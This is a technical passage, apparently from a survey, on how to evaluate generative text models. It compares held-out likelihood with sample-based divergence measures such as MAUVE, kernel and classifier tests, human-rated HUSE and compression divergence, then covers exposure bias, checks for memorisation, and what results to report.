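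Kernel Text Discrepancy (KTD), from Jiang and colleagues, is an MMD² with a Gaussian kernel. GPT-2 Large represents each token of a text by a state of 1,280 numbers. KTD projects these states onto 128 fixed random directions, sorts the values along each direction, and averages them within 64 equal groups. These 8,192 averages describe how the token states vary within the text. KTD also includes the last token's state, which depends on everything before it.

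A separate set of real texts determines the scales and the kernel's width. Exact copies have a similarity of 1, and two texts at the median distance have a similarity of e⁻² ≈ 0.14. The estimate leaves out comparisons of a text with itself, so two sets of real texts score zero on average and sometimes score below zero. The k-gram KL estimate, by contrast, is positive on average even for two sets of real texts.

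Here are both measures on collections of 1,024 texts of 1,024 tokens:

| Collection | MAUVE | KTD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real text | 0.962 | 0.000 |
| One passage copied | 0.004 | 1.020 |
| Versions of one article | 0.004 | 0.939 |
| A different passage repeated in each text | 0.052 | 0.246 |
| Unrelated passages stitched together | 0.826 | 0.043 |
| Mixture of repeated and stitched texts | 0.639 | 0.029 |

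Both measures detect collapse across samples, which generative perplexity and within-sample entropy missed. Only one of them scores the mixture as worse than the stitched texts. Every text in the mixture is defective, yet the mixture's KTD is close to the 0.026 of the best diffusion model in the same benchmark. An autoregressive model scored 0.017.

Rare faults barely affect a kernel measure. If a share ε of the samples comes from a faulty source B and the rest are perfect, then

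MMD²(P, G) = ε² MMD²(P, B) ≤ 2ε²

for a Gaussian kernel. With 1% gibberish, this is at most 0.0002. The same limit applies to a sampler that omits a kind of text making up 1% of the data, even though its forward KL is infinite.

### Classifier tests

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell samples from real texts. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, label equal numbers of each, shuffle them, train the classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the sources are identical, the classifier has a 1/2 chance of being right on each of the n test items, so its accuracy has mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√n). With 1,000 items, an accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. By their formula, a classifier whose true accuracy is 53% reaches significance at this level about 60% of the time with 1,000 test items and 95% of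 the time with 3,000. But texts used for testing aren't available for training, and flexible classifiers need a lot of training data.

The best possible classifier has an accuracy of 1/2 plus half the total variation distance between P and G. Any classifier's true accuracy therefore gives a lower bound on this distance, so a true accuracy of 75% means the distance is at least 0.5. The distance is symmetric, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether the sampler is missing real text or producing spurious text.

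The classifier's individual predictions can show where the samples and real data differ. If it gives a text probability c of being real, c/(1 − c) estimates the text's weight, P(x)/G(x). *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) recommends examining the whole distribution of these weights. Real data almost never contain a generated text with a weight near zero, and the sampler almost never produces a real text with a very large weight. To check the classifier, one can reweight the samples and see whether simple statistics, such as text length, then match the real data.

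An accuracy near 50% may only mean that the classifier is bad. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) warns that researchers can make a model look good by putting too little effort into the classifier. It also notes that accuracy can be surprisingly high for models that seem good. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) reports almost 100% accuracy at separating photographs of faces from faces generated by StyleGAN.

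We should expect the same for long texts. A divergence of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to about 10 nats over 1,024 tokens. If the log-ratio between the two distributions is roughly normal, the best classifier is then right about 99% of the time. Its accuracy would also be close to 100% for worse models, so it would be of little use for ranking them. Testing shorter excerpts spreads the accuracies out but ignores longer patterns.

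### Adding human ratings

Training a good classifier on raw text is hard, but Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier needs only a text's probability under P and its probability under G. It labels the text "real" when the probability under P is larger. An autoregressive sampler provides the probability under G. In place of the probability under P, they ask 20 crowdworkers to rate how typical a sentence is and average the ratings. On Reddit comments, this average had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of the sentence's frequency.

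Their measure, HUSE, represents each sentence by two numbers, its average rating and its log-probability per unit of length under the sampler. A classifier predicts each sentence's origin from its 16 nearest neighbours, and HUSE is twice the error rate. A value of 1 means that the two sets are indistinguishable, and 0 means that they are completely separable. Repeating the calculation with ratings alone gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. The diversity score is HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q, which is low when the sampler's probabilities reveal differences that raters missed.

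| Task and sampler | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News sentences, temperature 1 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Headlines, temperature 1 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Headlines, temperature 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Chat replies, temperature 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Chat replies, temperature 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

Lowering the temperature made the headlines' ratings almost as good as those of real ones, but HUSE fell by half. It fell because the sampler gave very low probability to many real headlines, such as "NFL's Bills shake up front office". Each score is computed from 100 real and 100 generated sentences, so its standard error is about 0.06. The fall in HUSE is clear for headlines, but for chat replies it could be due to chance.

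HUSE penalises both directions of error, and its two components roughly separate them. At this size it needs 4,000 ratings per sampler, and it also requires exact sampler probabilities, which diffusion models usually can't provide. The experiments used single sentences, and it remains doubtful whether people can rate how typical a whole article is.

### Compressing each set with the other's code

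Franca and Tong introduced Jeffreys coding divergence (JCD), which compares samples with real texts using compressors and needs no ratings or neural network. They fit one compressor to 512 real texts and another to 512 samples, then freeze both. On another 512 real texts, they measure how many more bits per byte the sample compressor needs than the real-text compressor, which is a proxy for forward KL. They then measure how many more the real-text compressor needs on 512 new samples, as a proxy for reverse KL. JCD is the mean of these two differences. An unfrozen compressor would learn the texts while encoding them, which would hide part of the difference.

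The method resembles immuneML's comparison of fitted models, but it avoids that comparison's bias by scoring only texts that neither compressor was fitted to. Each compressor predicts text one bit at a time. It counts how often 0 and 1 followed each context of up to 20 bits, then averages the predictions from all context lengths, weighting each length by how well it predicted the text used for fitting.

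Reporting the two directions separately helps distinguish unrealistic samples from samples that lack variety. The diffusion model Plaid had nearly equal excesses of 0.085 bits per byte on real text and 0.075 on samples. ELF-M had excesses of 0.181 on real text and 0.050 on samples, so its samples look locally realistic but cover less of the variety of real text.

However, 20 bits are only two and a half bytes, so JCD is a smoothed comparison of sequences of about three characters. The earlier points about short subsequences all apply to it.

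### What bounded tests can guarantee

None of these measures comes with a useful guarantee about the ranking of two text models. Aiyer and colleagues show what kind of guarantee is possible. A bounded test φ gives each text a value between 0 and 1, such as 1 if a program compiles and 0 if it doesn't. For a class F of such tests, they study the largest gap between the data and the model:

d(P, M) = maximum over φ in F of | average of φ under P − average of φ under M |

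If the class is simple enough, a finite test set can estimate this gap to any desired accuracy. For yes-or-no tests, "simple enough" means having a finite VC dimension, the largest number of texts that the tests can label in every possible way. The number of test texts needed for an error of ε is roughly proportional to the VC dimension and to 1/ε². A short list of tests needs little data. For example, with 100 yes-or-no tests chosen in advance and 1,000 independent documents, there is at least a 95% chance that all 100 observed rates are within 0.065 of the true rates.

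The class of all yes-or-no tests has infinite VC dimension, and its largest gap is the total variation distance. No test set can reliably estimate this distance, but we can still rank two models roughly. Let φ be the test on which M₁ and M₂ differ most. For total variation, φ(x) is 1 whenever M₁(x) > M₂(x). Choose the model whose average of φ is closer to the data's. If this is M₁, then

d(M₁, M₂) ≤ | φ gap between M₁ and P | + | φ gap between P and M₂ | ≤ 2 d(P, M₂)

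d(P, M₁) ≤ d(M₁, M₂) + d(P, M₂) ≤ 3 d(P, M₂)

The chosen model is therefore at most three times as far from P as the other, apart from sampling error. Suppose φ is 1 for 90% of M₁'s samples, 20% of M₂'s and 70% of the test texts. M₁ is closer on this test, since its average φ differs from that of the test texts by 0.2, while M₂'s differs by 0.5. Aiyer and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a factor below three for yes-or-no tests with infinite VC dimension. It is an open question whether a method can guarantee a smaller factor for tests that take intermediate values.

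For KL, no finite test set can guarantee any factor. Bounded tests avoid the problem because a kind of text that makes up a share η of the data can't change any test's average by more than η, but this also means they give little weight to rare failures. The factor of three is also weak for long texts. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the guarantee adds no information if the rejected model's distance is above 1/3, as it usually will be for whole documents. A modest list of tests for properties that matter to users is more useful for such texts.

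### Twelve models and six measures

Franca and Tong compared 12 trained models on OpenWebText, 11 of them diffusion models, along with their four untrained samplers. Each supplied 1,024 samples of 1,024 tokens, mostly with the settings its developers recommend. The same 1,024 real texts served as the reference throughout. Besides MAUVE and JCD, they used four measures:

- Gradient moment is the squared difference between the average gradients of GPT-2's loss on the two sets.
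- Energy distance has the same form as MMD², with distances in place of similarities. They applied it to handcrafted features of entities and discourse.
- Fréchet distance fits a Gaussian to the GPT-2 Large features of each set and compares the two Gaussians.
- MMD² here uses counts of three to five consecutive characters, with a kernel that compares only their averages, so it is a k-gram comparison in another form.

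These are the ranks of seven models among the 12, where 1 is best:

| Model | Generative perplexity | MAUVE | Gradient | JCD | Energy | Fréchet | MMD² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoBit-M | 1 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Plaid | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| ELF-M | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Autoregressive | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5= | 2 |
| LangFlow | 5 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
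| RePlaid | 9 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MDLM | 12 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5= | 4 |

CoBit-M has the best generative perplexity of the trained models but the worst average rank on the six measures. It ranks last on four of them, which is consistent with its samples being similar to one another. The extra sampling steps that improved its generative perplexity also increased the energy distance between its samples and real text.

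The measures disagree much more about the better models. Plaid is first on two and ninth on another, and LangFlow is first on one and ninth on another. Some of these differences are probably noise. The Fréchet distances of the top six models are all between 368.8 and 372.2. GPT-2 Large has 1,280 features, and 1,024 texts are too few to estimate how they all vary together, so much of each distance may come from the small sample rather than from a difference between generated and real texts. A comparison between two separate sets of real texts would show how much, but the real texts score exactly zero, which suggests that they were compared with themselves.

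Franca and Tong recommend checking that any proposed measure ranks the untrained samplers last. Two of the six measures, Fréchet distance and MMD², fail this check. The untrained samplers Mirror and the phrase bank have lower Fréchet distances than the trained model CoBit-M, and Mirror has a lower MMD² than both CoBit-M and another trained model, FMLM.

To separate the effect of the distance from that of the representation, they computed MAUVE, Fréchet distance, energy distance and MMD² with each of five neural encoders. With the encoder fixed, the four distances ranked the 16 samplers almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.97. Changing the encoder moved ELF-M from second to ninth. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* had similarly reported that different f-divergences gave the same rankings, but that the scores no longer reproduced known trends when a string comparison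 replaced the neural features. So if several distances computed on the same GPT-2 features agree, they provide little more evidence than one of them alone.

### Agreement with judges

Franca and Tong showed each pair of full texts to four language-model judges in both orders and converted the results into Elo ratings. Nemotron declined to choose a winner in 22% of comparisons. MiniMax-M3 declined in 93%, usually judging both texts bad, so its ratings are mostly noise.

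Nine people compared 35-word excerpts from the 12 trained models and from real text, which gave 300 usable comparisons. Nemotron's ratings agreed best with their judgments, with a rank correlation of 0.67. The approximate 95% interval is wide, from 0.16 to 0.90, because there were only 12 models. People rated ELF-M and Plaid above real text, but each source had fewer than 50 comparisons and the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

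Across the trained models, Nemotron's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with generative perplexity, so using it as a judge added little information about these models. Nemotron ranked CoBit-M third of the 12, while people ranked it ninth. The two rankings are hard to compare because the people saw only the first 35 words of each text.

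## How to find out why the two measures disagree

Held-out likelihood and sample quality can disagree even when both are measured correctly. Theis and colleagues showed this in 2015 with two artificial models, one with excellent samples and a very poor likelihood, the other with the reverse. In practice, a disagreement often has a simpler cause, such as a low sampling temperature or the model copying training text.

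### Good samples without likelihood, and the reverse

A lookup table of training examples produces good samples because each one is a real sequence. But it assigns zero probability to every new sequence, so its held-out loss is infinite.

The model with a good likelihood is a mixture. Let p be the true distribution and q be noise, and let

M(x) = 0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)

Exact samples from M are noise 99% of the time and come from the true distribution p the other 1%. M(x) is therefore never less than 0.01 p(x), so the loss on any real sequence is at most ln 100 = 4.61 nats higher under M than under p. For a sequence of 1,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0046 nats per token. By comparison, Theis and colleagues note that the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats even for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

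The same mixture can make samples look better. If p is any model with a good likelihood and bad samples, and q copies training examples, then 99% of the mixture's samples are real text, and its loss is at most 4.61 nats above that of p.

The noisy mixture would also work well for many tasks. Once it has read some real text x, its predictions are a weighted average of those of p and q, and the weight on p is

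0.01 p(x) / (0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x))

Noise almost never produces real English, so after a few words of real English this weight is close to 1, and the model then predicts almost exactly as p does. Theis and colleagues make this point about filling in missing pixels, removing noise and classifying images, and it applies equally to continuing a prompt.

A less contrived model has the same problem. Suppose a model is perfect except for a 0.1% chance of emitting a wrong token at each step. This adds only 0.001 nats per token to its loss, but 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of its 1,000-token samples contain an error.

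### How far the argument reaches

A difference of 4.61 nats per sequence is measurable, and looks negligible only when averaged per token. If each document has 1,000 tokens, the difference is 0.0046 nats per token, which is almost three times the standard error of 0.0016 in the earlier paired comparison on 1,000 documents. But the evaluator would learn only that one model is slightly worse, because a small weakness in predicting commas could produce the same difference as outputting noise 99% of the time.

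A very good likelihood does guarantee good samples, provided the sampler is exact. Call a sequence invalid if the source never produces it, and let b be the total probability that M gives to invalid sequences. Sorting sequences into valid and invalid can't increase the KL divergence, so KL(P||M) ≥ −ln(1 − b), which rearranges to

b ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(P||M))

With an extra loss of 0.01 nats per sequence, at most 1% of samples are invalid. The limit rises to 9.5% at 0.1 nats, 63% at 1 nat, and 99% at 4.61 nats. The noisy mixture therefore produces about as many invalid samples as a model with its loss can. For 1,000-token texts, keeping invalid samples below 10% requires an extra loss of about 0.0001 nats per token. Nobody can verify this on real text, because the entropy of the source is unknown. The guarantee is more useful for short sequences from a known source.

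For trained models, too, the appearance of samples is a poor guide to likelihood. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, estimated log-likelihoods for three generative adversarial networks that generated handwritten digits. The networks' samples were hard to tell apart by eye, but the estimates were 328.7, 543.5 and 625.5 nats.

### The disagreement in exact numbers

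The exclusive-or source from earlier allows an exact comparison. Each sequence has 100 blocks of three bits, and the true source has an entropy of 200 bits per sequence. A sample is valid if all its blocks satisfy the exclusive-or rule.

| Model | Extra loss per sequence, bits | Extra loss per symbol, bits | Bigram KL, bits | Valid samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
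| Breaks the rule in 1% of blocks | 1.45 | 0.005 | 0 | 37% |
| 1% true source, 99% fair coins | 6.64 | 0.022 | 0 | 1% |
| Fair coins | 100 | 0.333 | 0 | practically none |
| One valid sequence, repeated for ever | infinite | infinite | about 0.007 | 100% |

The bigram KL is zero in the first four rows because any two bits are still independent and fair. In the last row it is about 0.007 for a typical sequence, because the pair frequencies are slightly uneven by chance. Drawing more samples doesn't even them out, since every sample is the same. The bigram KL therefore gives fair coin flips a perfect score, and the only sampler it scores worse is one whose output is flawless.

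Held-out loss ranks the first four models correctly. Each of them gives all valid sequences equal probability, so its share of valid samples is exactly 2^(−x), where x is its extra loss in bits. The model that repeats one valid sequence doesn't follow this relation because it leaves out all the others.

Per symbol, the rule-breaking model and the mixture both look almost perfect. Three experiments tell them apart, and none of them requires knowing the rule in advance:

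- **Score the model on its own samples.** The rule-breaking model has an average loss of 201.5 bits on real sequences and 208.1 on its own. The mixture has 206.6 on real sequences and 299.1 on its own, so its typical output is nothing like the data.
- **Start from real data.** After ten real blocks, the mixture's weight on the true source is 91%, so 91% of its continuations are valid. The rule-breaking model has no such recovery, and only 40% of its continuations are free of errors.
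- **Truncate.** Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 removes every wrong bit from the rule-breaking model, which then matches the source exactly. The mixture still produces about 1% valid samples, because its early mistakes are not improbable under its own distribution.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) calls a model entropy calibrated if its average loss on its own samples equals its average loss on real text. A calibrated model can still be bad. For example, a model that treats each symbol in a 300-bit sequence as a fair coin flip has a loss of 300 bits on both its own samples and real data, even if the real data are far from random.

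### Diagnosis by symptom

With real text there is no known source to compare against, so the evaluator has to work back from the symptoms:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good held-out loss, but samples lack variety | Low temperature or truncation | Sample again at temperature 1 without truncation |
| Variety is still too low, or depends on numerical precision | The sampler does not draw from the model | Compare the drawn tokens with the model's probabilities |
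| Samples begin well and get worse | Errors accumulate | Compare samples with real text by position |
| Excellent samples, but poor held-out loss | Memorisation | Search for the samples in the training text |
| Large divergence that shrinks as samples are added | Too few samples | Compare real text with real text at the same size |
| Very low held-out loss, but ordinary samples | Contaminated test data | Score documents newer than the training data |

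Several causes can be present at once, and one can hide another. Sampling at temperature 1 is a good first test because it is easy and removes a deliberate difference between M and G. If the samples become varied and stay coherent, the original sampling settings caused the problem. If they become incoherent, truncation was hiding errors in the model.

Truncation can be worth using, but the usual methods raise the log-loss of the sampler's modified distribution on real text, which Cao and colleagues use to measure the sampler's diversity. The held-out loss of M doesn't reflect this increase, so a fair account of a truncated system should include both the better samples and the higher loss.

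### Checking the sampler

For an autoregressive model, you can test whether the sampler draws from M by taking the log-loss of each token it draws and subtracting the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at that step. For an exact sampler, this difference averages zero, even if the model fits the data badly. A clearly negative average means the sampler draws probable tokens too often. In the earlier four-symbol example, sampling at temperature 0.5 gives 1.36 − 1.75 = −0.39 bits per symbol.

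The test requires probabilities from a separate scoring run. If the sampler reports the probabilities after truncation, the drawn tokens will match them and the test will not detect the truncation.

Zheng and colleagues found the rounding fault in masked diffusion models after noticing that samples became less varied as the number of sampling steps grew, even though more steps should bring the sampler closer to its model. According to NVIDIA's account, text from runs of up to 50,000 steps kept repeating phrases such as "I bet!".

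A rough calculation shows why more steps made things worse. Early in a run of 10,000 steps, a masked position has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of receiving a word at each step, and otherwise stays masked. A word that should fill the position one time in 10,000 therefore has a chance of only 10⁻⁸ at that step, and it is chosen only if its random noise is very large. The 32-bit limit on the noise, about 16.6, removes more than 99% of that chance, whereas a word that should fill the position one time in ten loses less than 1%. Adding steps lowers each word's chance per step, so the limit removes most of the chance for more words.

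The masked models had looked competitive with autoregressive ones because their samples had lost variety. When Zheng and colleagues lowered an autoregressive model's temperature until its samples had the same entropy as the masked models' samples, the masked models had much worse generative perplexity than the autoregressive model.

### Do errors accumulate?

Held-out loss measures each prediction after real text, but during generation, even with an exact sampler, each prediction follows the model's own earlier output. Researchers call this difference exposure bias, and many have blamed it for text that deteriorates as it gets longer. By the chain rule, forward KL adds up the model's errors in contexts drawn from P, while reverse KL adds them up in contexts drawn from G. A model can be accurate in contexts from P but bad in contexts from G.

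In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) use a bound from imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. If the average error per step is ε in real contexts, the total error over T steps of generation lies between Tε, if errors don't accumulate, and T²ε, in the worst case. They measured the total error for the smallest GPT-2 on 20,000 prompts from Wikipedia, with texts of up to 512 tokens, and used another GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, as a substitute for the true distribution.

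Errors did accumulate. The total was 39% above the lower limit with ordinary sampling, 61% above with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and 25% above at temperature 1.2. Arora and colleagues describe the growth as nearly quadratic, but 39% is very small when the worst case is hundreds of times the lower limit. Another weakness is that the model standing in for the truth had also learned only from real text, so it may predict badly after strange text.

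They also report that log-perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with the error per step in real contexts but at only 0.40 with the accumulated error per token. These correlations, taken across text lengths for one model, show that perplexity doesn't track how error accumulates within a text, but not that it ranks different models wrongly.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, found almost no accumulation of errors. They gave a Transformer either real text or its own output as a prefix, let it continue, and divided the score of the continuations after real text by the score after its own. If exposure bias were serious, this ratio would be well above 1 and grow with prefix length. For prefixes of 20 to 60 words, the ratios on five measures were all between 0.998 and 1.008, and rose at most very slightly. Shuffling the words of a real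 prefix raised the BLEU ratio to 1.06 for 20 words and 1.10 for 60, so the test could detect a damaged prefix. Even then, the model wrote fairly good text after the shuffled words.

These prefixes were short, and BLEU is poor at detecting lost meaning. Cao and colleagues studied longer texts with a more sensitive measure. They prompted base models from four families, ranging from 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, with 128 tokens of real text and let them generate up to 1,024 more. At each position, they compared the entropy of the model's predictions in its own text with its loss on real text. The entropy kept rising, while the loss stayed level or fell slightly. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported such a rise in entropy for an LSTM and GPT-2.

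Larger models did better on code but barely better on Wikipedia articles and stories. Cao and colleagues explain this with a simple theory in which everything after a token seen only once in training goes wrong. If token frequencies fall with rank r as r^−α, the chance of drawing such a token from m training examples is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). For code, α was about 1.5, so a thousand times as much data would cut the chance tenfold. For the stories, α was 1.11, and the same reduction would take about 10¹⁰ times as much data. With only three datasets, the match between this theory and the measurements is suggestive at best.

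Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowers the entropy of the model's output but raises its loss on human text. In the largest tuned models, the entropy was too low. The upward drift in entropy in base models therefore doesn't reliably predict how a chat model behaves.

These studies conflict less than they seem to, because a slow drift over a thousand tokens could easily be invisible over 60 words. The evidence supports the view that ordinary samples from base models gradually deteriorate, but not the view that one odd word usually ruins everything after it. The earlier figure of 63% counts samples with at least one wrong token, and a story can recover from a wrong token more easily than a proof can. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) similarly argues that errors don't compound uniformly. If they did, most samples would fail, yet taking the most common answer from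 several samples often improves accuracy.

Errors do more harm in tasks with many dependent steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the knowledge and plan they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step still fell as the number of steps grew, and models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the context. Larger models had the same weakness, though letting a model reason before answering reduced it.

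Schmidt disputes that the training method is at fault. Training on real contexts follows from the chain rule and maximum likelihood, and a model with enough capacity could match its training distribution that way. On this view, exposure bias is a failure to generalise, judged by some measure other than likelihood. The cause affects which remedy to try, but an evaluator can look for the deterioration without knowing the cause.

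The most direct check compares samples with real data at each position. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) did this for a model that generates trading messages. The researchers took 4,096 held-out contexts, had the model generate 500 messages after each, and computed the KL divergence from the true continuations for each successive group of 25 messages. The divergence was 3.1 times as large in the last group as in the first. The same statistic for two sets of real continuations stayed flat, so noise or a change in the data along the sequence can't explain the rise. Further training aimed at reducing this problem lowered the accumulated divergence by 26% (95% interval 20% to 33%), whereas continuing the original training made no difference.

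For text, one can repeat the comparison with real prefixes of different lengths. If the model's next 100 words are much better after 800 real words than after 800 generated ones, its own earlier output is making them worse. If they are equally bad, the model writes poorly that far into a text even when the preceding words are real.

### Looking for memorised text

When samples are excellent but the held-out loss is poor, the model may be copying its training data. The basic check is to search the training data for long runs of tokens from the samples. The same search with held-out documents provides a necessary baseline, because real documents also share quotations and licences. If 12% of the samples but 2% of the held-out documents share a run of 50 tokens with the training data, the model is repeating training text far more often than new real documents do.

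A search for exact matches misses altered copies. Theis and colleagues showed the same problem with images, where people often check for copying by displaying each sample beside the closest training image. Shifting a picture by two pixels could change which training image was closest, so a model that stored shifted copies would pass this check. In text, changing the names in an article would break up the long matches, so the search should also include documents that share many short matches with the sample. Even then, the search won't detect a model that has overfitted without copying and can produce only a small fraction of the plausible texts.

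When the model provides likelihoods, comparing its loss on training and held-out documents is a useful second check. It easily detects the mixture that copies training text 99% of the time. If that mixture is equally likely to copy any of a million training documents, its loss on each one is at most ln(1,000,000/0.99) = 13.8 nats for the whole document, while its loss on a new document of the same length could be thousands of nats. This model would score well on both held-out loss and ordinary sample comparisons, so copying is worth checking for even when the two measures agree.

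Wu and colleagues used the gap between training and test likelihood to test the common suspicion that generative adversarial networks memorise their training data. The gap was much smaller than for variational autoencoders of similar size, so the networks were not simply memorising. Their likelihood was poor because they missed whole regions of the data, including some in the training set.

*How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) proposes reporting three numbers instead of a single divergence. The first measures how many samples resemble typical real data, and the second measures how much of the real data the samples cover. The third, authenticity, measures how many samples are new rather than copies, exact or noisy, of training examples. A sampler that copies its training set can score perfectly on the first two, so authenticity has to be a separate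 number. All three depend on how one represents the data and measures distance.

### What to report

A small set of samples can also hide a rare fault. If 100 samples contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, so a claim about quality needs the number of samples beside it. Jiang and colleagues add that evaluators shouldn't silently discard empty or malformed outputs, because doing so changes the sampler under test. A report that lets readers trace a disagreement would include:

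- the held-out loss per byte and per sequence, whether it is exact or a bound, and a paired interval for each difference between models;
- the sampler's temperature, truncation, number of steps and numerical precision, with results at temperature 1 alongside those at the preferred settings;
- the divergence in both directions, the k or representation behind it, any smoothing constant, and the result for real text against real text at the same size;
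- for long texts, the loss and the divergence by position;
- the share of invalid outputs and of duplicates across samples;
- the share of samples that overlap with the training data, next to the same figure for held-out text;
- the samples themselves, so that other people can apply different measures to them.
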